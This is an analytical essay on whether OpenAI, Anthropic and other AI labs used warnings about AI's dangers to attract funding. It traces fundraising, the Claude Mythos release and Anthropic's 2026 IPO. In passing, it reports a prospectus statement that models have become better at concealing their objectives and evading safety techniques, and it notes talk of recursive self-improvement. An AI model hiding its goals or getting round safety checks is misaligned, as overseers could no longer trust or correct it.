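By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. In July Sutskever estimated that the hardware could eventually cost under $10 billion. He added that if they had found the right algorithm, there might be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years. The same month Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and suggested that these were another reason to change course. He had already complained to colleagues at another of his companies that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making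 OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that much of Musk's testimony in 2026 was about the search for enough money to compete with Google.

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk about what potential funders had told him. He said that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments".

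This is close to an experiment, because the same people heard the same founders describe the same technology, and they wanted to put in more when they could own a share. If fear of extinction had been their main reason for paying, a donation should have appealed to them about as much, since it would have funded the same research. The comparison isn't perfect, because rich people generally have more to invest than to give away. Still, the argument Brockman reported as persuasive was a date for AGI, and he found that people mostly wanted a stake in it.

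Later in the same email, Brockman wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground." To keep it, he said, OpenAI should try to remain a non-profit, give governments unbiased advice and put more effort into safety, instead of offering the "fig leaf" that Musk had noticed at other institutions, since "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He plainly regarded a reputation for caution as an asset, as the trusted steward argument would predict. But he proposed to earn it by spending money on safety and forgoing profit, which suggests that his concern was sincere. OpenAI gave up the purely non-profit form fourteen months later.

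Before that, the founders considered selling a digital currency. Some of the safety team objected, and Musk refused to support the plan on the grounds that OpenAI would lose its credibility. Altman then looked for companies that would accept a cap on their returns. Shivon Zilis, an adviser who carried messages between Altman and Musk, wrote in March 2018 that four or five large corporations were interested with returns capped at 50 times their investment, apparently "just for access reasons", meaning that they wanted to be near the technology.

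OpenAI announced its "capped-profit" company in March 2019, with the first investors' returns limited to 100 times their stake. The draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk has a paragraph on the dangers of machines with badly specified goals, malicious users and an economy that grows out of control. It also predicts that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than the company would owe its investors and staff. Altman told Musk that the investors all understood they should never expect a profit. But Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* also quotes him as saying that a successful OpenAI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything of value that anybody could ever reach. He offered this as a reason why one group of investors should not have it all, though an investor could easily have heard it as a reason to invest.

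### GPT-2 and Microsoft's billion

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and declined to publish the full version "due to our concerns about malicious applications". It was worried about fake news, spam and impersonation rather than human extinction. The press made the model sound more frightening than OpenAI had, and some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse. In 2026 Anthropic restricted a model called Claude Mythos on similar grounds, with far more at stake.

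OpenAI announced its capped-profit company less than four weeks after it introduced GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Both deals were under way before OpenAI's warning about GPT-2, though the sequence fits the critics' claim. In April 2018, Altman hoped to move on the first investment round within weeks, and that December he told Musk that he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

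On 12 June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and to Bill Gates. In the unredacted passages (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Scott remarked on how ambitious OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, were, and on how that ambition was shaping their chips, networks and data centres. Quartz reported that he had once been "highly dismissive" of such work, but became "very, very worried" when he examined the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, who ran the company's finances, as a good explanation of why he wanted to do the deal. Confino (2024) describes the exchange as the start of Microsoft's investment in AI.

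So the executives behind OpenAI's first billion-dollar investment feared Google. Much of the email is still blacked out, and GPT-2 may have helped persuade them by showing what OpenAI could do. But the visible part follows the same reasoning as in the 1980s, with Google as the feared rival instead of Japan. Gates, however, predicted that Microsoft would "burn" the billion dollars, as Nadella recalled in an interview reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

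OpenAI later warned on its website that investors could lose everything and would be wise to think of their money as a donation, according to heise online's *Investments are donations*. The company's reasons were that its mission came before profit and that nobody could be sure what role money would play once AGI existed. The warning gave OpenAI some legal protection, as the risk section of a prospectus does, but the company was also making a very large promise, that its product might make money obsolete.

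The investors wanted a financial return, unlike donors. In 2025 the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to invest $40 billion in OpenAI and made half of it depend on a restructuring that would lift the cap on returns. Investors who expected AI to make money obsolete would presumably have cared less about the cap.

### Anthropic changes its audience

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The company formed a safety team before it had a product. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with the technology. Some also mentioned personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Altman.

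Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022 from a similar circle of investors. He was then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people rank AI among the world's most serious dangers. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year. In its announcement of the second round, Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company" and said that it would build experimental infrastructure to explore and improve the safety of large models. It named no product and gave no sales forecast, so anyone who invested on the basis of that announcement was funding safety research.

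AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) summarises a presentation for investors by Anthropic, which the news site TechCrunch obtained that year. Anthropic wanted up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. It planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as any then available. It wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" and that the companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

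Anthropic presented safety as a product feature, saying its training method made its chatbot less harmful and easier to steer than ChatGPT. Customers had practical reasons to like this. Fortune points out, under the heading "Safety leads to sales", that businesses also want to know whether a model will follow instructions and why it gives the answers it does.

The sentence about getting too far ahead is hard to reconcile with the founders' dislike of reckless racing. They may have believed both, since anyone who thinks the leader will control a dangerous technology has a reason to want the lead. Either way, Anthropic changed its message for a new audience, much as OpenAI had. Both companies raised their first money from people who were already worried about AI. When that money ran short, they pitched automation and winning to investors who weren't worried.

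### The 2023 statement and a company with nothing to sell

The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 mentioned no company or product and seems to have been aimed at governments and the public. Its signers included Hassabis, Altman, Amodei, Bill Gates and many professors. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, also signed, a few weeks after resigning from Google so that he could speak freely. Another signer, Kevin Scott, had argued in a 2019 email for investing in OpenAI because he was worried about Google. He may well have feared that AI might end humanity then too, but in the email he expressed only the worry about Google.

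Musk signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause. According to OpenAI, he started a competitor, xAI, that same month. He announced it in July. His signature is therefore poor evidence that he wanted everybody to stop. This doesn't prove that his fear was insincere, because he had been expressing it since before OpenAI existed.

Safe Superintelligence is a better example for critics than either company's pitch. Ilya Sutskever founded it with two partners in 2024, after leaving OpenAI. They announced that they would build only a safe superintelligence and would not let product cycles or short-term commercial pressure distract them. The company's name promises safety and also implies that superintelligence could be dangerous. Within three months the company had raised $1 billion with about ten employees. In 2025 it raised $2 billion more at a valuation of $32 billion, though it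 still had nothing to sell.

Andreessen Horowitz was one of the first investors in Sutskever's company, although Marc Andreessen had ridiculed fear of AI as a moral panic the year before. The firm is very unlikely to have invested out of fear, and it had other reasons to back Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist and had helped to start the modern boom in AI. In 2025 it also led a funding round for Thinking Machines Lab, founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Like Sutskever, she had no product, but she did not build her pitch around superintelligence or extinction. She raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, which was twice as much as Sutskever's first round and at more than twice the valuation. Investors seem to have been willing to back a famous former OpenAI leader without a product or a pitch about AI's dangers.

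### Dates of warnings and of funding

The table pairs some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's main funding rounds with the last prominent statement about AI's future that the company or its chief executive made before each round. It leaves out Anthropic's first two rounds, which the company raised before its leaders had much of a public audience. Other people might choose different statements, so the table is only a rough check.

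| Money announced | Last prominent statement before it | Tone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2015: $1 billion in pledges | Altman: AI will most likely lead to the end of the world | Warning | 6 months |
| OpenAI, July 2019: $1 billion from Microsoft | OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 | Warning | 5 months |
| OpenAI, January 2023: reported $10 billion from Microsoft | Altman: the worst case is "lights out for all of us" | Warning | Under 2 weeks |
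| OpenAI, October 2024: $6.6 billion | Altman's essay on a coming age of abundance | Hopeful | 9 days |
| OpenAI, March 2025: $40 billion | Altman's essay on cheap AI and economic growth | Hopeful | 7 weeks |
| Anthropic, May 2023: $450 million | Anthropic's "core views" on AI safety | Warning | 11 weeks |
| Anthropic, September 2023: up to $4 billion from Amazon | Amodei tells the Senate that AI could help people make biological weapons | Warning | 9 weeks |
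| Anthropic, October 2023: up to $2 billion from Google | Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10% to 25% | Warning | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic, November 2024: $4 billion from Amazon | Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" | Hopeful | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, March 2025: $3.5 billion | Amodei criticises a summit in Paris for neglecting AI's dangers | Warning | 3 weeks |
| Anthropic, September 2025: $13 billion | Amodei predicts heavy losses of entry-level office jobs | Warning | 14 weeks |

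Warnings came before eight of the eleven funding rounds, but this means little because Amodei warns several times a year. The gaps between warning and round range from days to months, with no obvious pattern. Four of the eight warnings concern dangers short of extinction. The closest match, in January 2023, is weaker evidence than it looks because newspapers had already reported the talks between Microsoft and OpenAI when Altman made his remark.

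The extinction statement fits the fundraising theory worst, because someone who wanted to frighten investors into investing would sign before raising money. Anthropic announced its $450 million round a week before Amodei signed, and OpenAI did not announce another large round for sixteen months.

Altman also became more optimistic in public as OpenAI raised more money. In February 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. His September 2024 essay, published while OpenAI was closing a $6.6 billion funding round, did not mention extinction and described only one specific drawback, disruption to jobs. He may have used fear to win over idealistic donors and researchers, then dropped it when he no longer needed them. He may instead have changed his mind or learned that large investors and regulators prefer good news. Under any of these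 explanations, he did not think fear would sell the $6.6 billion round.

Optimism about AI can also be used to attract investors. The Verge (2024) read Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" as an appeal to investors to buy "a stake in humanity's radiant future". The New Republic later read his gloomy 2026 essay as an appeal to investors too. Each reading is plausible alone, but if we accept both, any essay Amodei publishes counts as a pitch, and the timing of his essays isn't evidence either way.

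### Companies that do not warn

The heads of the largest technology companies have mostly played down fears of AI, contrary to the theory that developers promote fear to raise money. Nadella told an interviewer in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, even if it came fast. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has called Musk's fears "hysterical", and at a dinner in 2014 he reportedly tried to talk Musk out of voicing them because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world.

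None of this hurt their companies. In the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion. But Nvidia isn't a clean comparison, since it sells chips to the companies that do warn about AI. If their warnings brought in money, a good part of it would go to Nvidia, even if Huang gave no warnings himself.

Mistral is a fairer comparison because it is a start-up. In June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, it raised €105 million when it was four weeks old and had no product. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, regards talk of AGI as a kind of religion. In September 2025 investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion. A critic could attribute the gap to fear, but Anthropic's much higher revenue, two-year head start or easier access to American capital could also explain it. The comparison shows that a young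 AI company can raise large sums without stoking fear, but not whether Mistral would have raised more if Mensch had tried to frighten people.

Companies that warn about AI have lobbied in different ways. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, as one would expect of a company hoping to shut out small rivals. But in 2022 OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. In 2024 it joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, and by 2025 Altman was telling the Senate that mandatory approval before release would be "disastrous". Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its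 costs, but he vetoed it. In 2025 Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian law that makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI's record looks like that of most big companies, which support the idea of regulation but oppose specific rules. Anthropic's lobbying has matched its warnings more closely, though SB 53 required little change from it, since it already published safety plans of this kind. SB 53 is also poorly suited to shutting out start-ups, because its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Anthropic's campaign for tighter controls on chip exports to China is more consistent with self-interest, since those controls do hold back its competitors.

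## Two cases from 2026: a restricted model and a record stock market listing

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the general public. The company wrote that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that criminals could do great damage with such a tool. It gave access to about fifty organisations that make or maintain important software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair their code first. It also offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

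Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic described a few flaws in detail, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It kept nearly all the others secret, as security researchers normally do, because more than 99% of them were still unfixed. Human experts had reviewed only 198 of the model's reports, so the figure of "thousands" was an extrapolation.

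Two weeks later, Sam Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing" on the podcast Core Memory. He compared Anthropic to someone who says he has built a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter. His criticism could still be right, but he runs Anthropic's closest competitor and was poorly placed to object to restricted models. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019, and in the same month as Mythos it limited a cybersecurity model to vetted users.

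Some security experts were also doubtful. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, called the announcement a PR play that had worked. The security start-up AISLE gave eight other models, some of them small and cheap, the sections of code where Mythos had found its showcase flaws. All eight found the most prominent flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. But AISLE had already picked out the relevant code, and most of the work is finding one bad function among millions of lines.

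Later evidence mostly favoured Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though the simulated network had no defenders watching it. A single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla's engineers added that an elite human researcher could have found all the flaws they had seen.

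In July Anthropic reported a result that outsiders could check much more easily, because any competent cryptographer could follow the mathematics. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, after experts had examined the scheme for two years without discovering it. HAWK's designers had every reason to defend their work, but they withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

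So the model could do roughly what Anthropic had said, and the charge of hype was wrong on the main point. This doesn't refute Altman's charge, which was about motive, because a company can market itself with true statements. When Mythos appeared, David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, said that people had to take the threat seriously, but he also complained about Anthropic's history of scare tactics. In October 2025 he had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened lawmakers into passing rules that suited it.

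There were also more ordinary reasons to restrict the model. A draft announcement that leaked in March described it as very expensive to run, and a company short of computing power gains little from a public launch. The organisations that got early access were also customers any software company would want.

A second restriction, in June, looks more self-serving. Willison (2026) reproduces a passage from the documentation for Mythos's successors in which Anthropic said it would make one of them, Fable 5, less useful to people trying to build competing frontier models, without users being able to tell when this happened. Anthropic's reason was that recent models could speed up their own development. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Jeremy Howard, a prominent AI researcher, pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for the same research. He argued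 that if the research was dangerous, the leading lab should be the one to stop. Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry. The company may well have believed its reason, but the restriction would also have protected its lead.

About seven weeks after announcing Mythos, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February. Critics who say that Mythos raised money can point to this increase, but Anthropic's sales had grown even faster. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the May valuation at 20.5 times the annual rate of sales that Anthropic stated that month. The February valuation was about 27 times the rate it stated then, so investors were paying less for each dollar of sales after the warning than before it. This doesn't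 rule out an effect, because the ratio tends to fall as any company grows, and Mythos may have attracted customers whose spending is part of the sales figure. But those customers would have been paying for a model that finds flaws in software rather than paying out of fear.

### A resignation before the share sale

Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO on 1 June. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, announced his resignation. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon called the safety work at both companies too weak for the pressure it was under, but not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who could see the hazards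 carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

Coxon's finances are better evidence that this was "not a marketing stunt" than his insistence, since anyone running a stunt would say the same. He had unvested equity in Anthropic, which employees normally forfeit when they resign, and he left about ten weeks before the public could buy the shares. He also had equity in OpenAI. If he kept it, he would have gained from any scare that made the whole industry look more powerful, but he would have gained more by staying at Anthropic and having equity in both companies. Nolan reported that on the day the shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside Anthropic's headquarters to more than a hundred protesters who wanted a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI.

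Coxon's career does support one part of the critics' account, because talk of danger helped Anthropic hire someone who trained its models. He had joined the company earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, a news site.

Evan Hubinger replied the day after the resignation. His estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years got most of the attention. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and the company was "not clearly on track" to do so. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. These remarks were more awkward for Anthropic than the estimate, because a company that sells itself as the trusted steward of a dangerous technology needs people to believe it can manage the danger, and Hubinger was in charge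 of that work.

American law also limits what a company may say to promote its shares between filing for an IPO and selling them. A publicity stunt by a senior employee during those months could have caused trouble with the regulator, and it would have been strange for Anthropic's lawyers to approve one. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) treated the exchange as a problem for those lawyers, calling the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raising the question of how they would word it.

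That month, Dario Amodei also warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. Many readers thought Hubinger's post was a blunder, but Amodei did nothing to calm people down afterwards.

### The prospectus

The lawyers' warning in Anthropic's IPO filing became public on 26 October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had already described it from a draft on 29 September, so investors had seven weeks to consider it before they bought shares.

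ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints the full sentence, which is far more guarded than the headlines. It begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks if people develop and run them without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic adds that the risk is greatest if somebody misuses, copies or weaponises such systems, or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic does not say that it shares the concerns, and it gives no probability, although Amodei had put the chance of disaster at 10% to 25% and Hubinger had given his own figure seven weeks earlier.

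*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a close reading of the filing by a writer who thinks AI may well kill everyone. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly, treats alignment mostly as routine engineering, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his view, the company wanted a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as it could.

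If Anthropic's leaders thought that fear of extinction attracts investors, the prospectus was an obvious place to use it, but they described the risk more mildly there than they do in interviews. A critic could fairly reply that lawyers tone down everything, but they would have had less reason to tone down a warning than a boast, because companies are rarely sued for exaggerating their risks.

The sentence is there because Anthropic has a legal duty to disclose risks, and after Hubinger's post it could not plausibly claim to be unaware of the idea. The State of AI contrasts this duty with the previous five years, when talk of existential risk had no downside for Anthropic and set it apart from its competitors.

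Much of the press coverage focused on the length of Anthropic's risk section. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI and had sold shares in June, had 38, by Ortutay's count. But the section's length is little indication of how much it concerns extinction. Mills reports that Anthropic's section runs to 69,800 words and Meta's ran to 15,600, but the second longest in the comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not thought to pose an extinction risk. Most of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business risks, such as long contracts for computing power that it must pay for regardless of customer demand.

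When Anthropic discusses dangerous AI, it mostly describes risks to its business. It warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic accident. It says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well they behave. It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon may put customers off. The dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a security risk. A federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic's caution about AI lost it a large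 customer, which is decent evidence that the caution was not only for show.

The founders' letter comes closest to the pitch that critics describe. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," the founders write, "and anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good." As in the critics' account, the founders present the danger as a result of the power. They add that they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. This is a mild form of the trusted steward argument, and a hospital or a car maker could make a similar one.

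### Self-improving AI as a selling point

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the physicist Max Tegmark accused Anthropic of being two-faced about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that Anthropic's executives warn in public that recursive self-improvement could cause human extinction, but boast in private to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage".

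Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. In September, Amodei wrote that it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems".

In a video Anthropic made for its roadshow, the presentations a company gives to investors before an IPO, co-founder Tom Brown boasts that the company keeps discovering "compute multipliers", which are ways to train the same model with less computing. Willison published a transcript on 11 November. With a fourfold multiplier, Anthropic can train a model that used to need 100 units of computing with 25, or use all 100 to train one that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers combine, so a fourfold and a twofold one together give eightfold. According to the transcript, they "create a competitive advantage for us that's hard to replicate". Anthropic expects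 the discoveries to come faster "as we approach recursive self-improvement", when Claude will find new multipliers entirely by itself.

Tegmark was right about the substance but got two details wrong. The phrase "competitive advantage" describes the multipliers, with self-improvement as the way to produce more of them. The video was also not private, since a blogger was able to transcribe it the day after the roadshow began. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus much as Tegmark interpreted the video. He says that "closing the loop", Anthropic's phrase for AI that builds its own successor, is the core of the business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this.

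The institute's older evidence is weaker. It cites the 2023 investor presentation, in which Anthropic promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". TechCrunch took those words to refer to the company's existing training method, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers but does not design its successor.

The evidence for Tegmark's charge of hypocrisy is fairly good, but it doesn't show that fear raises money. Anthropic described the same technology as frightening to the public and as profitable to investors. If its managers believed that danger attracts investors, they would have had no reason to separate the two descriptions. Other companies have raised money with the profitable description alone. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* mentions Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million to build a system as smart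 as "50,000 PhDs", and Inherent, which raised $50 million for a similar aim.

A wider group of opponents made a different accusation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges. Its signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone could sign the statement because it objects to Anthropic's claim to be safe. When a company promotes its safety record, it is not appealing to fear at that moment. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also promoted its safety when she told an audience at the Nasdaq exchange, a few hours before trading began, that Anthropic's "safety-first" culture set it apart from other technology companies.

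### The share sale

Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion. It sold 980 million at $83 instead. Ingram (2026), in *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, notes that the price was well above the range. The $81.3 billion it raised beat the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June.

Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at just over $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, for a value of about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That left buyers at the offering price with a 17% gain, near the historical average for a first day of trading in America, and buyers at the opening price with a 13% loss. By 28 November, Nolan reported, the company's value had slipped "closer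 to" $1 trillion. The phrase is vague, but a value of $1 trillion would mean a share price of about $55, far below what buyers in the offering had paid.

How successful the listing was depends on what people had expected. AllMind reported that on 6 September, two days before Coxon resigned, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of being worth at least $2 trillion on its first day of trading. At the offering price, it was worth about $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than that threshold.

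Investors seldom explain a purchase, so the best guide to what they thought they were buying is what Anthropic showed them. Anthropic opens the prospectus by calling AI "the most consequential technologies in human history" and predicts that it will change the economy more than electricity or the internet did. The risk factors begin on page 26. In the roadshow video, Anthropic presents Mythos, the model it had considered too dangerous to release in April, as highly skilled at engineering. Mythos got Claude running on a new family of chips in three days, a job that used to take dozens of people several months.

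Buyers also accepted an unusual lack of control. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. An independent trust elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted in June that this arrangement might make some investors pay less for the shares. If so, Anthropic's commitment to safety lowered the share price, although foun    ders' control might have lowered it at any company.

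### Whether the warnings changed the price

Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, for more than it had asked, ten weeks after Hubinger, one of its senior researchers, said that AI might kill everyone. The warnings may have helped, but investors had other reasons to buy. The company's quarterly revenue had grown roughly twelvefold in a year, and it was the only major AI lab on the stock market apart from SpaceX, which also makes rockets. That growth and scarcity could have filled the offering without Hubinger's warning.

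The case that the warnings hurt rests mainly on the half a trillion dollars missing from Anthropic's valuation, but the timing weakens it. The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic’s $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) still used the $2 trillion figure on 19 September, eleven days after Coxon resigned, when interested investors had already read about him. Several other things went wrong later. Anthropic's sales growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, there was a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia, and worries about an AI bubble led investors to sell technology shares. Wall Street also fell sharply on the day of the debut. Any of these is a more natural reason to pay less for an AI company than a risk that would wipe out every other investment too.

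The ratio of Anthropic's value to its sales gives some support to the view that the warnings made no difference. Mowshowitz gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so the offering price valued it at about 22 times annual sales, compared with 20.5 times in May. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because companies usually calculate an annual rate from their latest month instead of a whole quarter. Still, investors paid about the same for a dollar of sales after a resignation, an estimate of extinction risk and a prospectus that listed many dangers as they had in May. Nothing in the record points to a boost from fear, though it is possible that one offset a drag from the falling market.

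The September warnings and the prospectus contained little that was new to investors. Amodei had been quoting his odds of disaster since 2023, and anyone thinking of buying Anthropic's shares already knew what kind of company it was. Prices respond to new information, so if years of warnings had made Anthropic seem more powerful or more trustworthy, the $965 billion valuation in May already reflected that belief. Comparing prices before and after September would miss it.

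## Where the money has gone

If years of warnings made AI companies look more valuable, the effect should show up in investment across the whole industry, not only in Anthropic's share price. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The table lists the report's figures, in billions of dollars, beside the events people most often credit for the boom.

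| Year | Private investment in AI | All corporate investment in AI | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 43.1 | 79.6 | |
| 2019 | 58.2 | 103.3 | |
| 2020 | 73.8 | 221.9 | |
| 2021 | 145.4 | 360.7 | |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 253.3 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 201.0 | Open letter (March) and extinction statement (May) |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 253.0 | Anthropic's sales reach a rate of $1 billion a year (December) |
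| 2025 | 344.7 | 581.7 | Anthropic's sales reach a rate of $9 billion a year (December) |

### What the totals count

Both columns come from Quid, a firm that tracks deals. "Private investment" means venture capital, private equity and similar funding for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The wider total adds takeovers, minority stakes and share sales to the public. Takeovers can raise this total without giving anyone more to spend on AI, because the money only moves from buyers to sellers. Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2025) notes that Quid's private figures leave out public money and companies' spending on their own research and data centres. The omission of public money matters most for China, where state funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

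Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-ups, has the best running count for 2026. *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026) reports that start-ups of every kind raised $510 billion in six months, compared with $440 billion in all of 2025. Crunchbase found that AI received $242 billion in the first quarter (Digital Applied, 2026) and more than 70% of the $205 billion raised in the second. *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that start-ups raised another $159 billion in the third quarter, of which $102 billion went to AI. These figures add up to about $490 billion for AI in nine months.

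Other firms get different totals. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q1 2026* (2026) puts all venture funding in the first quarter at $330.9 billion, compared with Crunchbase's $305 billion. KPMG's third-quarter total is $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). Estimates of AI funding differ much more, because firms disagree about what counts as an AI company. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) gives AI just over a quarter of venture funding in 2025, while Crunchbase's quarterly figures suggest about half. Of Crunchbase's $440 billion total, those shares would be a little over $110 billion and about $220 billion. Quid, which also counts private equity and includes companies that use AI in retail, teaching and drug discovery, gets $345 billion for the same year. Comparing an early year from one source with a late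 year from another can therefore greatly distort the growth rate.

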